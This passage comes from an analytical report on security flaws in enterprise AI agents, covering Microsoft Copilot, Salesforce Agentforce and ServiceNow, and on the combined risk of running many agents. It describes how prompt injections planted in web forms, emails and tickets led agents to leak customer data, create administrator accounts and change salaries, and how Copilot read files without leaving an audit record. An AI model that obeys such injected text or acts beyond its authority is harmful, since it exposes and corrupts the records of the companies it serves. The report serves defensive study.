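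The rule could also limit an attack like EchoLeak, since an attacker can't steal a confidential email from a conversation if Copilot never adds it there. There is no evidence that anyone exploited the two problems together, but a company that relied on its labels as a second layer of protection was less protected than it thought.

Microsoft said its "access controls and data protection policies remained intact", but acknowledged that Copilot hadn't behaved as intended. The customers' rules were still in their settings but had no effect on these messages, and an administrator who checked the settings would have seen nothing wrong.

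A company could have caught the fault by testing the rule itself. Redmond, who writes for Office365ITPros, tried this after the fix reached his tenant. He sent a message labelled "Confidential" about an invented "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about it. Copilot replied that it had found an email but couldn't disclose the contents. He thought Sent Items was an obvious folder for Microsoft to test before release. He also called for a report on whether the fault had always existed or came from a later change, since the answer would show how long customers had lacked the protection they had set up.

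### Files missing from the log

In 2025, Copilot's audit log, the record of who opened which files, was also unreliable. Companies need this log to find out what happened when a safeguard fails.

On 4 July that year, Zack Korman of the security-training company Pistachio noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without that file appearing in the audit log. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* explains that this could happen by accident or be caused deliberately by an employee. Someone about to join a competitor might read confidential files through Copilot without leaving a record of which ones. A hospital that had to account for every use of a patient's file might unknowingly have gaps in its records.

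Microsoft completed a fix in mid-August. Office365ITPros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) tested it and found that the log now listed the files Copilot had used. But the fix gave companies no way to identify which entries were missing from their older logs.

Korman says Microsoft had no plans to tell customers about the problem. Microsoft rated the flaw "important", one level below "critical", and therefore didn't give it a CVE number, which would have put it in the public catalogue. This was consistent with Microsoft's policy, as Korman concedes, but it was a poor result for customers, who might have had to reconsider an investigation or a legal filing that relied on the log, even though they had nothing to install.

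Microsoft could also have acted sooner. heise online's *AI assistant* reports that Michael Bargury of Zenity had shown the problem in a talk at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024. For about a year after that, anyone who had seen the talk could have known how to use Copilot without leaving a full record.

The repair also didn't guarantee complete logs for every company. Microsoft's documentation says Copilot activity is logged automatically if a company has enabled auditing. But security teams often copy those records into a separate monitoring system, and SANS's *What Your M365 Logs Are Not Telling You* (2026) warns that Copilot's records can silently fail to arrive there if the team hasn't set up the right feed.

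### Did researchers get there before criminals?

The best defence of Microsoft's record is that researchers reported EchoLeak, SearchLeak and CoSnitch privately, Microsoft fixed all three, and no one has publicly identified a victim. Because Copilot runs in the cloud, Microsoft could fix the flaws for every customer without waiting for administrators to act. If the software were installed on each customer's computers, some customers might leave a flaw unpatched for years.

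Widespread abuse of EchoLeak seems unlikely, since there are no known victims. If criminals had used it against thousands of companies, some of the stolen data would probably have turned up in blackmail demands or been offered for sale.

A few targeted thefts would be much harder to rule out. An attacker using EchoLeak could hide the malicious email from the Copilot user, and Varonis says that CoSnitch's outgoing traffic looked like Copilot's normal use of the web. Even a complete audit log might show only that an employee asked a question and Copilot opened some files. In the statement Goldman quotes, Microsoft doesn't explain how it established that no customers had been affected.

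*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) argues that investigators need an agent's activity logs to understand what went wrong, and that public incident reports usually leave out such sensitive details. Microsoft and its customers hold most of that evidence for Copilot, so outsiders can't check for themselves whether an attack took place.

Criminals may also have been close behind the researchers. CoSnitch stayed unfixed for eight months after Varonis reported it. In its notice, Microsoft credits three people with finding the flaw: one at Microsoft, one at Varonis and one with no company named. Microsoft doesn't state whether they worked separately, but if they did, a criminal could plausibly have found it too.

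Nobody got ahead of the confidential-email bug. Customers discovered it because Copilot was already summarising their messages.

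## What did the failures of Salesforce and ServiceNow agents show?

The Copilot flaws mostly let outsiders read information. Salesforce and ServiceNow hold a company's core records, such as orders, login permissions and salaries, and agents on both platforms can change them. Someone who gains control of such an agent may therefore be able to alter records as well as copy them.

Accounts of five cases became public between September 2025 and September 2026. Researchers extracted customer data in the two Salesforce cases, and testers also changed records in the three ServiceNow cases.

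### ForcedLeak

Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature lets companies collect information from possible customers, or "leads", through a web form. Suppose the kettle shop has such a form for cafés that want to order in bulk. Whatever a visitor types goes into the shop's customer database, and an employee may later ask an Agentforce agent about it.

Noma Security found that a visitor could type instructions into the form and the agent might follow them. In Noma's demonstration, the agent looked up the email addresses of the company's other leads and added them to the web address of an image. When an employee's browser tried to display the image, it would send those email addresses to the image's server. Willison's *ForcedLeak* calls this a "classic" example of the lethal trifecta that also made EchoLeak possible.

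Salesforce defended against this by having the browser load images only from a list of trusted web addresses. But one address still on the list had expired, so Salesforce no longer controlled it and anyone could buy it for $5, according to The Hacker News (2025).

Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025, about seven weeks after Aim published its account of EchoLeak, so Salesforce already had a public example of data leaving through an approved address. Salesforce completed the fix on 8 September, according to BeyondMachines' *Critical flaw in Salesforce Agentforce enables data exfiltration through AI agent exploitation*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports that the company took back the expired address and began enforcing its list of trusted addresses for agents. A spokesperson told Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, that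 the patches stop agents from sending output to untrusted addresses.

ForcedLeak's CVSS score was first 9.1 and later 9.4, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*. Noma said it could affect any organisation that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead switched on. That describes who was exposed, and gives no number of companies that lost data. Noma also sells security for AI agents and had recently raised $100 million, SecurityWeek notes, but Salesforce's patch confirms that the problem was real. (The criminals who stole data from many Salesforce customers in 2025 used connected apps instead.)

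Noma's demonstration only copied data. A stranger could have used the same form to change records only if the company had given its agent actions that change them. If the kettle shop's agent could only answer questions about enquiries, it could not change them. But a sales team might also want the agent to mark an enquiry as promising, assign it to a colleague or offer a discount, and a stranger's text might have triggered those actions too.

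Salesforce's patch would not have stopped an attacker from adding a false discount to the shop's database, because the attacker only needs to get an instruction to the agent. The patch blocks untrusted web addresses, which helps against data theft because the attacker has to get the data out of the company.

### PipeLeak

In April 2026, Capsule, the firm that found the ShareLeak flaw in Copilot Studio, described a second attack through Salesforce's sales form. As in ForcedLeak, a stranger put instructions in an enquiry, and an employee later asked an agent to review it. The agent then fetched customer records and emailed them to an outside address. One submitted form could expose many records, according to longform.social.

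In PipeLeak, the agent sent data out through an email tool that the company had given it. ForcedLeak had instead relied on a browser loading an image, which Salesforce had never meant agents to use for sending data. Salesforce had described its earlier patch as a block on untrusted web addresses, and such a block doesn't cover email.

Less is known about Salesforce's response to PipeLeak. According to Capsule, Salesforce acknowledged the prompt injection. The OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, states that Microsoft and Salesforce issued patches. But the entry's summary is AI-generated, so it is weaker evidence than Salesforce's statement about ForcedLeak.

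Sending an email is a write action, so Capsule's agent did more than read. Capsule used the email to steal data, but a hijacked agent might also send a false message. If a stranger could choose both the recipient and the text, the kettle shop's agent might promise a supplier's competitor a contract or tell a customer to pay into a different bank account. The recipient would have good reason to believe the message because it would come from the shop.

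The shop could limit the agent's email to the address on the enquiry it is reviewing. Because the attacker fills in that address, the shop would also have to stop the agent from opening any other customer's record during the task. The attacker would then get back little more than the text they had typed. Both limits belong in Salesforce's fixed rules rather than in the agent's written instructions.

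### ServiceNow's agents could recruit one another

Aaron Costello, then head of security research at AppOmni, showed in November 2025 that a ServiceNow agent with little power could bring in one with much more. The attack used a feature called agent discovery. If an agent can't finish a task alone, a coordinating program searches for another that can help, even if nobody has linked the two.

Three defaults made this possible, according to AppOmni. Both language models that customers could choose for these agents supported discovery. ServiceNow automatically put agents in the same team if an administrator published them to the same chat channel. It also marked each published agent as discoverable. Costello writes that companies often didn't realise their agents were in a team.

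Costello tested two agents that ServiceNow supplied. One read support tickets and sorted them into categories, and the other could read, create and update records. Costello used an ordinary user account, which could file tickets but couldn't read anyone else's, to file a ticket containing hidden instructions for any agent that read it.

An administrator then asked the sorting agent to categorise the ticket. Following the instructions, the sorting agent called the record agent, which opened a restricted ticket and copied its contents into the ordinary user's ticket, where the user could read them. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

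The agents could open the restricted ticket because, under ServiceNow's default, they were using the administrator's permissions. This is the confused deputy problem again, since the ordinary user acted with an administrator's authority through two agents.

The attack exposed the restricted ticket and also changed the ordinary user's ticket. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and to email the contents of records outside the company. An employee with permission to file tickets could therefore have gained control of the whole system.

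#### Was this a flaw?

When Costello contacted ServiceNow, its security team confirmed that the agents were behaving as intended. ServiceNow then clarified the behaviour in its documentation but didn't patch it.

Costello's own findings support much of ServiceNow's position. Costello writes that "controllable configurations" made the attack possible, so administrators could prevent it, for example by putting the sorting agent and the record agent in separate teams so that they never interacted. The attack also worked only if the agents' tools ran autonomously. In supervised mode, the administrator who had asked for one ticket to be categorised would have seen a request to edit a record, which should have looked odd.

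Discovery is also useful because it lets agents find each other without someone linking them in advance. For example, an employee who changes her surname may need new details in the HR system, a new email address and a new door pass. The agent that receives her request can find others to do the parts it can't. At its annual conference in May 2026, ServiceNow promoted agents that work across departments (TechTarget, 2026), so it has a strong commercial reason to make it easy for agents to pass work to each other.

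AppOmni has a commercial interest too, because the article promotes AgentGuard, a product Costello built that monitors ServiceNow agents for this kind of behaviour. Even so, the two companies agree on what the agents did but disagree about whether the platform's maker or the customer should have to prevent it.

Making new agents discoverable by default is a poor choice, even though ServiceNow is right that discovery worked as designed. An administrator who publishes a ticket-sorting agent has decided to let it read tickets, but probably not to let it use another agent on its team that can assign roles. Better documentation helps administrators who already suspect a problem, but according to Costello, many didn't know the teams existed. If ServiceNow made new agents undiscoverable by default, customers who wanted discovery would have one more setting to change, but those who never changed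 it would be safer.

ServiceNow itself writes that secure AI depends on "how autonomy is defined and managed". By that standard, it matters which other agents an agent may call, because access to another agent can expand what it does as much as a new tool would.

### BodySnatcher

On 23 October 2025, AppOmni reported a more serious problem to ServiceNow. An attacker who knew an administrator's email address could take over a customer's system through one of its AI agents, without an account or password. Costello, who found the flaw, called it BodySnatcher. The public catalogue lists it as CVE-2025-12420, with a CVSS severity score of 9.3.

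#### Two weak checks at the door

Virtual Agent, ServiceNow's older chatbot, can be used from other programs such as Slack and Microsoft Teams, so an employee can ask for a new laptop there without opening ServiceNow. For this to be safe, ServiceNow has to verify that the message comes from a program the company has approved and identify the employee who wrote it.

An outside program can prove its identity with a secret, which works like a password. When ServiceNow extended Virtual Agent to support AI agents, it supplied new connections that used the same secret for every customer. According to AppOmni, the secret also never changed. Anyone who obtained it from one company's system could use it to connect to the system of any other company that had the connections active.

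The connections also accepted an email address as proof of identity, without requiring a password or a second check such as a code from a phone. An outsider with the secret could give the administrator's address, and ServiceNow would treat everything in that conversation as coming from the administrator. A company's usual sign-in protections did not apply, because the outsider never went through the sign-in page.

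These are ordinary security mistakes unrelated to language models. Costello rates the risk from them alone as "relatively minimal". An impostor could send a message to the company's support staff in an administrator's name, perhaps asking them to create an account for a contractor. But ServiceNow sent all replies to an address set in advance, so the impostor couldn't read them. The support staff might also have become suspicious.

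#### An agent that could write to any table

ServiceNow shipped example agents to every customer that installed its AI agents application. One, the Record management AI agent, could create records in any table of the customer's database. ServiceNow keeps user accounts in one table and the roles that set their permissions in another, so the agent could create an administrator by adding a record to each.

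Costello demonstrated this by posing as an administrator and having the agent create a new user with the administrator role. Costello then reset the account's password and logged in, gaining full access to the platform as an outsider.

An impostor could use the older, scripted chatbot only for what its designer had built in. The example agent accepted a goal in ordinary words and worked out the steps itself, so an impostor could ask for almost anything the agent's tools and the administrator's permissions allowed.

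The agent also removed the protection that came from one-way communication. The impostor couldn't read replies, so they couldn't have stolen a file through the conversation. But they could still create an account, then log in and read whatever they wanted.

A company could be at risk even if it didn't use the example agent. Costello found that an active agent could run through an internal part of Virtual Agent even if no one had made it available in a chat channel. Administrators generally believed that an agent couldn't run outside testing until someone had done so. An administrator who saw no powerful agents in the company's chat channels might therefore have wrongly concluded that outsiders had nothing to exploit.

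Even Costello, an experienced researcher, may have underestimated this agent at first. The earlier research on agent discovery describes an agent of the same name as limited to tables for tasks, such as tickets. If it was the same agent, its reach was much wider than that.

#### An approval step the attacker could answer

In BodySnatcher, the tool that created records was in supervised mode, and the agent asked for confirmation before creating the account and again before assigning the role. Both requests went to the impostor, who was the person in the conversation. In the attack through agent discovery, such a request would have gone to a real administrator.

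The impostor couldn't see the approval question, because replies went elsewhere, but could still send an answer agreeing to it. The approval step therefore checked only that whoever requested the action still wanted it. To stop an impostor, the question would have to go to the real administrator by another route, such as an app on their phone, or to a second person.

Costello recommends requiring a second proof of identity when ServiceNow links an outside user to an account. This would have stopped BodySnatcher before the agent was involved, but it wouldn't help against the discovery attack, in which a genuine administrator started the task.

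#### The fix and its limits

ServiceNow acknowledged the report the same day. By 30 October, a week later, it had fixed the systems it hosts and emailed its customers. It replaced the shared secret and removed the example agent. Customers with hosted systems generally didn't have to do anything, but those running ServiceNow on their own computers had to install an update. Microsoft, by comparison, took about five months to fix EchoLeak.

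MITRE's public catalogue entry, *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), followed on 12 January 2026. In it, ServiceNow writes that the flaw could let an outsider impersonate a user and do anything that user was allowed to do. The description doesn't mention the agent's role, but ServiceNow filed the flaw under "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", the category for software that runs with more privileges than it needs. This fits Costello's emphasis on what happened after the login.

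Costello calls BodySnatcher "the most severe AI-driven security vulnerability uncovered to date". Severity scores don't support the claim, since ForcedLeak scored slightly higher and Microsoft gave EchoLeak the same 9.3, but the consequences give it more support. EchoLeak exposed what Copilot had gathered for one conversation, whereas BodySnatcher could give an attacker control of the whole platform, including the power to change records and lock out the people responsible for them.

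TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation* reports that no exploitation was known when the flaw became public. On 14 January, CISA recorded exploitation as "none" but judged that attackers could automate the attack. An intruder would have acted under a real administrator's name, so a company checking its logs might have mistaken the intrusion for routine work. The company could look for administrator accounts that nobody remembers creating, which are easier to spot than a copied file.

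Costello calls ServiceNow's changes "point-in-time fixes" because a customer can build an agent as powerful as the one ServiceNow removed. Costello advises companies to review agents before use and disable those they no longer need. ServiceNow's AI Control Tower, its console for overseeing agents, flags any that have been idle for more than 90 days. This 90-day rule wouldn't immediately catch a newly installed example agent, and BodySnatcher shows why a company should also check the agents that come with a product.

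### The agent that changed salaries

ServiceNow found a similar problem in a 2025 internal security test, when its staff got an agent built for routine HR requests to change employees' salaries. Cross (2026), in *ServiceNow Limits AI Agent Access After Salary Glitch*, attributes the story to an interview that ServiceNow's chief technology officer, Pat Casey, gave to Analytics India Magazine.

Cross's account is second-hand and inconsistent on the most important detail. Cross first writes that the agent had "read access to salary records" and that the testers manipulated it into writing to them, but elsewhere that the agent had a function that could write to the salary database, though it wasn't supposed to use it. The second version is much more plausible, because clever wording can lead a model to misuse a tool it has but can't give a read-only connection write access.

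Cross doesn't say how many salaries changed, or whether the testers used real payroll records or a copy. The story is evidence that one agent had a dangerous tool and could be persuaded to use it, but it is little evidence of how often that happens. Most accounts of such failures come from firms that sell protection against them. This one is unusual because the platform's maker described a failure in its own agent, although ServiceNow also sells the AI Control Tower as part of the solution.

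Suppose the kettle shop has an HR agent that tells employees how many days of leave they have left. It needs to read one number for one person. If the shop connects the agent to the HR system with a ready-made set of functions, one of them may update pay. The builder tests the agent with questions about leave, gets correct answers and never sees the pay function. Leaving that function out would be safer than writing "Do not change salaries" in the instructions, because no message could then lead the agent to use it.

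Role masking and delegated access could also have limited the damage, depending on which user the agent was acting for. If the agent read a hostile message, these controls would stop it from changing salaries when it acted for an ordinary employee, but not when it acted for an HR manager.

Cross reports that Casey thinks companies shouldn't fully automate high-stakes work and that some decisions need a person's approval before the agent acts. In May 2026, ServiceNow's president similarly told Fortune (2026) that an agent that changes payroll has to be right, traceable and possible to stop every time. A language model can't meet that standard alone, so the surrounding software has to block the change unless someone authorized to make it has approved it.

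ServiceNow's customers already treat departments differently. TechTarget reports from the company's 2026 conference that an approach suited to an IT help desk may not suit HR, where mistakes are more serious. Someone can forward a laptop request that an agent sent to the wrong team, whereas a salary error means an employee is paid the wrong amount.

### Why changed records are harder to protect

EchoLeak showed the need to control what data can leave the company. The ServiceNow cases show that such controls are far from enough once an agent has write access. The table compares what the testers did in each case and whether they had to send data outside the company to do harm.

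| Case | What testers read or copied | What testers changed | Did the attack need a way out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForcedLeak | Email addresses of leads | Nothing reported | Yes, through an image |
| PipeLeak | Many lead records | Nothing in the database reported; the agent sent an email | Yes, through email |
| Agent discovery | A restricted ticket | A ticket's text; in other tests, a user's role | No, an employee could read the result inside ServiceNow |
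| BodySnatcher | Anything an administrator can open, after logging in | A new account and its role | No, the new account was a way in |
| Salary test | Not reported | Employees' salaries | No |

A company also has to respond differently to a changed record than to a copied one. If an attacker copies the kettle shop's customer list, staff can keep using the original because it is still correct, but if the attacker changes the list, the shop has to find out which entries are false before it can rely on any of them. Suppose a hijacked agent lowers one café's agreed price from $40 to $4 a kettle. The order system takes the price from the record and the invoice repeats it, so each later check compares copies of the same wrong number.

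Some changes are easy to reverse but have effects that aren't. An administrator can remove a role in seconds but still has to find out what the holder did with it. If an agent adds $250 a month to an employee's pay and nobody notices for four months, HR can correct the salary with one edit, but the company has to ask the employee to return $1,000.

Good records make this work much easier. ServiceNow uses its AI Control Tower to log what agents do and check whether the results drift from what people intended, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). To investigate a changed price, the shop would need the log to show the old and new prices and the text the agent had read before it made the change. If the log showed only that an administrator had edited the record, the investigator would suspect the wrong person.

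## How does exposure add up across agents and organisations?

The salary test involved one agent at one company. Many companies run hundreds of agents, connect them to several systems and buy them from the same few suppliers. Aggregate exposure is the total possible harm across all agents, connectors and customers, and it can be large even if each agent looks safe enough on its own. It grows as staff add agents, as agents link data that used to be separate, and as more customers depend on the same supplier.

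### Many agents in one company

Suppose each agent at a company has a 0.1% chance each year of a serious failure, such as leaking customer records, and that one agent's failure doesn't affect another's chance of failing. The probability that one agent avoids a serious failure for the year is 0.999. The probability that two agents both avoid one is 0.999 × 0.999, and for n agents it is 0.999ⁿ. More generally, if each agent's yearly chance of failure is p, the chance of at least one failure among n agents is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

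| Number of agents | Chance of at least one failure in a year | Expected number of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.01 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 1 |

The 0.1% figure is invented, and real agents differ widely. But the formula shows why an administrator can't judge the combined risk of 1,000 agents by reviewing each one separately. A reviewer could correctly find each agent acceptable, and the company would still probably have a failure within the year.

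Removing agents reduces this chance about as much as improving them. The chance would fall to 39% if the company either removed 500 of its 1,000 agents or halved p for all 1,000. Removing agents that nobody uses is usually cheaper.

Adding agents increases the possible harm less steadily than it increases the chance of a failure. If ten agents can all open the same list of 2,000 customers, they expose 2,000 customers in total, not 20,000. An eleventh agent with the same access gives an attacker another way in but exposes no more data, whereas a single agent with access to payroll could greatly increase the possible harm.

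### When agents fail together

Agents on the same platform share its software, and often a model, a login or a secret. A fault in any of these can at once affect every agent that shares it, so their failures aren't independent.

In the extreme case, 1,000 agents depend entirely on one platform, which has a 0.1% chance of failing in a year. Each agent's risk is still 0.1%, and the expected number of agent failures is still one a year, the same as if the agents failed independently. But with a shared platform, either no agents fail in a given year or all 1,000 do.

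| | Independent agents | Agents that all fail with the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures in a year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 63.2% | 0.1% |
| Chance of ten or more failures | About 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail | Practically zero | 1 in 1,000 |

Real agents fall somewhere in between. If half of each agent's risk is its own and half comes from the platform, the chance of at least one failure is about 39%, and the chance that all 1,000 agents fail together is 1 in 2,000. The expected number of failures is still about one.

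The same arithmetic applies to 1,000 shops with one agent each. A shop that assesses only its own risk calculates 0.1% whether or not the shops share a platform, so it has no reason to notice the difference. The supplier, insurers and investigators would notice, because with a shared platform they might have to deal with 1,000 failures in the same week. Before BodySnatcher, ServiceNow used the same secret for every customer, which created this kind of shared risk.

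A shared platform may be more or less likely to fail than a small company's own system. Criminals have a stronger reason to attack it, since one break-in can give them access to many companies. But a large supplier can afford much better security than a small company, and many small companies are probably safer on its platform than on their own computers.

### Linking systems that were separate

The kettle shop's email, orders and payroll used to be in separate programs with separate logins, so an employee had to copy information from one to another. An agent with connectors to all three can move the information without an employee copying it.

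An agent connected to k systems can link k(k − 1)/2 pairs of them, so the number of possible links grows faster than the number of systems. With three systems there are three pairs, and with ten there are 45. If a shop adds payroll to an agent that already reads customers' emails, a stranger's email might now influence what happens to salary records. The payroll program is as well protected against outsiders as before, but an outsider might now affect its records through the agent without breaking into the program.

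Joshua Wright, of the security firm Counter Hack, coined the term "authorization sprawl" for a related problem, in which intruders move from system to system using access that the company has already granted (Krebs on Security, 2025). Security teams often miss such attacks because the intruder breaks no rule. In August 2025, criminals used access of this kind against hundreds of companies at once.

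### The Salesloft Drift theft

Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to answer visitors and find possible customers. The Record reports that Salesloft, which sells software for sales teams, had acquired Drift the year before. Drift needed an OAuth token to save a visitor's details in a company's Salesforce system. An OAuth token is a digital key that lets one program use another without a password. Drift held these tokens for many customers.

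Salesloft hired Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, Mandiant found that an intruder had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing program code, from March to June 2025. The intruder then got into the part of Amazon's cloud where Drift ran and took the customers' tokens.

Google's report *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the thieves used the tokens from 8 August to at least 18 August to export large amounts of data from companies' Salesforce systems, including customer accounts, sales opportunities, user details and support cases. They then searched the data for passwords and for keys to other services, such as Amazon's cloud and the data-storage company Snowflake. Google believes they were mainly after these credentials.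 It found no flaw in Salesforce's core platform, which accepted the requests because the tokens were valid.

Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August. Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift but, according to Krebs on Security, didn't say in its notice that tokens had been stolen. On 28 August, Google warned that the problem went beyond Salesforce. The thieves had also read email in "a very small number" of Google Workspace accounts connected to Drift, and Google advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift as compromised.

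Sources differ on how many services that covered. CyberScoop counted 58 outside tools that Drift could connect to, while Krebs on Security wrote of hundreds, including Slack, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI. The thieves may not have used every token they stole. Google confirmed access to Salesforce data and to those few email accounts.

#### Three minutes at Cloudflare

The internet company Cloudflare used Drift on its website and kept its support cases in Salesforce. According to Cloudflare's (2025) timeline of the theft, an intruder logged in on 12 August and spent part of the next few days learning how much data there was and how Cloudflare organised it. On 17 August, the intruder copied the text of the support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide the theft, but investigators reconstructed it from other logs.

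Salesforce and Salesloft told Cloudflare about the theft on 23 August, three days after Salesloft cancelled the tokens. Cloudflare searched the stolen text and found 104 keys to its services, which customers sometimes pasted into support requests. Cloudflare replaced all 104 and found no suspicious use of them.

A chatbot's token had therefore opened a support database, and the text in that database contained keys to other companies' accounts. An administrator could have found the chatbot's link to the database in a list of connectors. The database's link to those accounts wouldn't have been listed, because customers had created it by typing the keys into a text box.

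#### How many companies lost data?

Experts estimated that the theft may have affected 700 or more organisations, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025). By early September, 22 companies had publicly confirmed that they were affected, The Hacker News (2025) reported. The estimate could still be right, since a company may have no duty to disclose such an incident, but nobody has published a full list of companies that lost data.

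IT Pro's *The Salesloft hackers claim they have 1.5 billion compromised Salesforce records* reports the hackers' own figure, which is weak evidence because people who demand money for stolen data have a reason to exaggerate how much they hold.

In another campaign that summer, criminals phoned employees of Salesforce customers, posed as IT support and persuaded them to connect a malicious app, according to Microsoft (2026). The criminals had to deceive each company separately, and an alert employee could stop them by hanging up. In the Drift theft, customers' employees had no such chance because the break-in happened at Salesloft, their shared supplier.

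#### What part did AI play?

The attackers stole tokens from the maker of an AI product, but there is no sign that they used its AI. No published account describes a prompt injection or an action by an agent. Stealing the same tokens from the maker of an ordinary web form would have exposed the same data.

The theft still matters for enterprise agent platforms because their connectors depend on similar standing access. Google's account of the Drift theft describes only copying, but an agent that handles refunds needs permission to change records, so a thief with its token might be able to change them too.

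Disconnecting two systems stops new copying, but someone still has to find and delete the existing copies. When Salesforce cut off Salesloft as a precaution, Salesloft told customers that its sales agents would keep working with data they had already copied from Salesforce.

### Gainsight and Klue

In November 2025, criminals attacked through apps from another supplier, Gainsight, which makes software for managing existing customers. Google knew of more than 200 potentially affected Salesforce systems, according to TechRadar's *Google security experts say Gainsight hacks may have left hundreds of companies*. TechRadar also reports that the data stolen through Drift included Gainsight's files, and that this theft led to the second attack.

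If so, the failures of the two suppliers weren't independent either. The estimates of 700 and 200 may also overlap, since a company could have used both products. According to TechRepublic's *Salesforce Confirms New Breach Linked to Gainsight Apps*, the attackers said that the two campaigns together affected "almost 1000 organisations", but nobody has confirmed that figure.

The same method worked again in June 2026. Microsoft reports that an intruder broke into Klue, a market-research platform, and used its credentials to copy customers' Salesforce data. It says the theft in all these campaigns "often appeared indistinguishable from legitimate Salesforce usage". Microsoft sells software for detecting such thefts and promotes it in the same article. Microsoft describes no action by an AI agent at Drift, Gainsight or Klue.

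### ServiceNow's missing login check

In June 2026, ServiceNow disclosed that an API endpoint on its platform had been answering some requests without requiring a login. According to SC Media, a researcher or customer had reported the problem on 22 April. Someone began querying customers' data on 2 June, and ServiceNow fixed the systems it hosts on 5 June, 44 days after the report. The Hacker News (2026) repeats a Reddit user's unconfirmed claim that ServiceNow had known since 7 April and hadn't considered the problem urgent.

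ServiceNow acknowledged that the queries had succeeded at "a subset" of customers, and a spokesperson said "it was not broad". TechInformed reported that the company hadn't disclosed how many customers were involved or what kinds of data. ServiceNow attributed the activity to security researchers and customers doing their own tests. The researchers told ServiceNow that they had kept no data.

Cory Michal of AppOmni, the security firm that found BodySnatcher, agreed that researchers had been active but said that at least one computer linked to the queries also seemed to have targeted other companies' cloud services. The incident is therefore a confirmed case of unauthorised access, but whether it included theft is still disputed.

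Neither ServiceNow's statements nor Michal's mention a role for AI agents. Like the Drift theft, the fault exposed many customers through one supplier, though Michal said it affected only certain versions and configurations. Customers with hosted systems couldn't fix it themselves. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, another security firm, said they could also easily miss the evidence, because the requests looked like routine guest account activity in the logs.

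A more serious flaw followed in July. It was in ServiceNow's AI Platform and could let an outsider run code on a customer's system. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *ServiceNow security advisory (AV26-693)* (2026) cites reports that attackers were exploiting it. ServiceNow said it had no information about attacks on its instances, according to ThaiCERT's *ServiceNow Warns of Severe RCE Vulnerability in AI Platform*. Despite the product's name, neither notice describes a role for AI agents.

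### Three families of models

Companies that use different platforms may still depend on the same language model. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 products in the AI Agent Index rely on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. They warn of "single points of failure" through price changes, outages and safety regressions, in which a new version behaves less safely than the old one.

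Suppose 1,000 shops use refund agents from five different makers, and all the agents run on the same model. An update makes the model slightly more likely to follow instructions in customers' emails. Every shop's risk rises on the same day, although none of the shops changed anything.

A worse model wouldn't expose data as directly as a stolen token. An attacker would still have to email each shop, and the damage would depend on what each agent could do. An outage would stop all 1,000 agents at once without exposing any data.

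Nine of the 30 products let customers choose among model providers, which reduces their dependence on any one provider. HubSpot's Breeze supports only OpenAI's models. Even where customers have a choice, switching in an emergency is risky unless they have already tested their agents on the second model, because the same instructions may produce different behaviour.

Relying on a few models also has advantages. Staufer and colleagues point out that evaluators can concentrate on understanding those few. If OpenAI, Anthropic or Google then fixes a fault, the fix can reach thousands of companies as quickly as the fault did.

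### What do incident surveys measure?

In October 2026, ServiceNow published a poll in which 88% of UK firms reported a security incident involving agents in the past year. Only 36% of those polled said they could contain one in under 24 hours (Kelly, 2026, *88% of UK firms have had an “agentic security incident”*). ServiceNow polled cybersecurity leaders, who should know more than most employees about their firms' incidents. But ServiceNow sells a product for controlling agents, so it benefits if buyers are worried.

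The result depends heavily on what counts as an incident, which could be anything from an agent opening an unnecessary file to the theft of a customer database. An industry report from February 2026 also arrived at about 88%, counting "confirmed or suspected" incidents, according to Intelligibberish's *88% of Organizations Report AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Under that definition, a firm could count a strange log entry that turned out to be harmless.

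Other surveys produced quite different numbers. DIGIT's *Half of Firms Report AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports on research by the software company Gravitee, published 18 days after Kelly's article. A survey by the research firm EMA asked a different question and found that 65% of enterprises had seen agents act beyond their intended scope, according to Mascellino's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (2026). An agent can exceed its scope without harming anyone, and it can leak data while doing the job its builder gave it, as Copilot could have done in EchoLeak.

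Even if the 88% figure were accurate, it would be a poor guide to how risky a typical agent is. If every firm had 100 agents and their failures were independent, a 2.1% risk per agent in a year would be enough for 88% of firms to have at least one incident. With 1,000 agents per firm, the risk per agent would need to be only 0.21%. The percentage also doesn't measure how much harm the incidents did.

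ServiceNow's security chief, Ben de Bont, called the year's widely reported agent incidents a warning about deploying AI without the right controls. Kelly's main example is the July 2026 case in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That case began in OpenAI's testing, so it is poor evidence of how often agents on enterprise platforms cause incidents at ordinary companies.

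The polls suggest that many security leaders have had to deal with some problem involving agents, but they can't be used to count thefts. Forecasts are even weaker evidence. In a survey published by Arkose Labs, which sells protection against automated fraud, 97% of enterprise leaders expected a serious incident involving autonomous systems within 12 months. The same survey found that 57% of organisations had no formal controls for agents. This figure is more useful than the forecast because respondents were describing the current state of their own companies.

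### Flaws, thefts and forecasts

The known thefts and the demonstrated attacks on agents hardly overlap. The thieves didn't need an agent to do anything, and the demonstrated attacks have no known victims. Attacks through agents may be rare because stolen tokens are easier to use, or may only seem rare because they are hard to detect.

| Type of evidence | Examples | What happened | Part played by an AI agent or assistant |
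|---|---|---|---|
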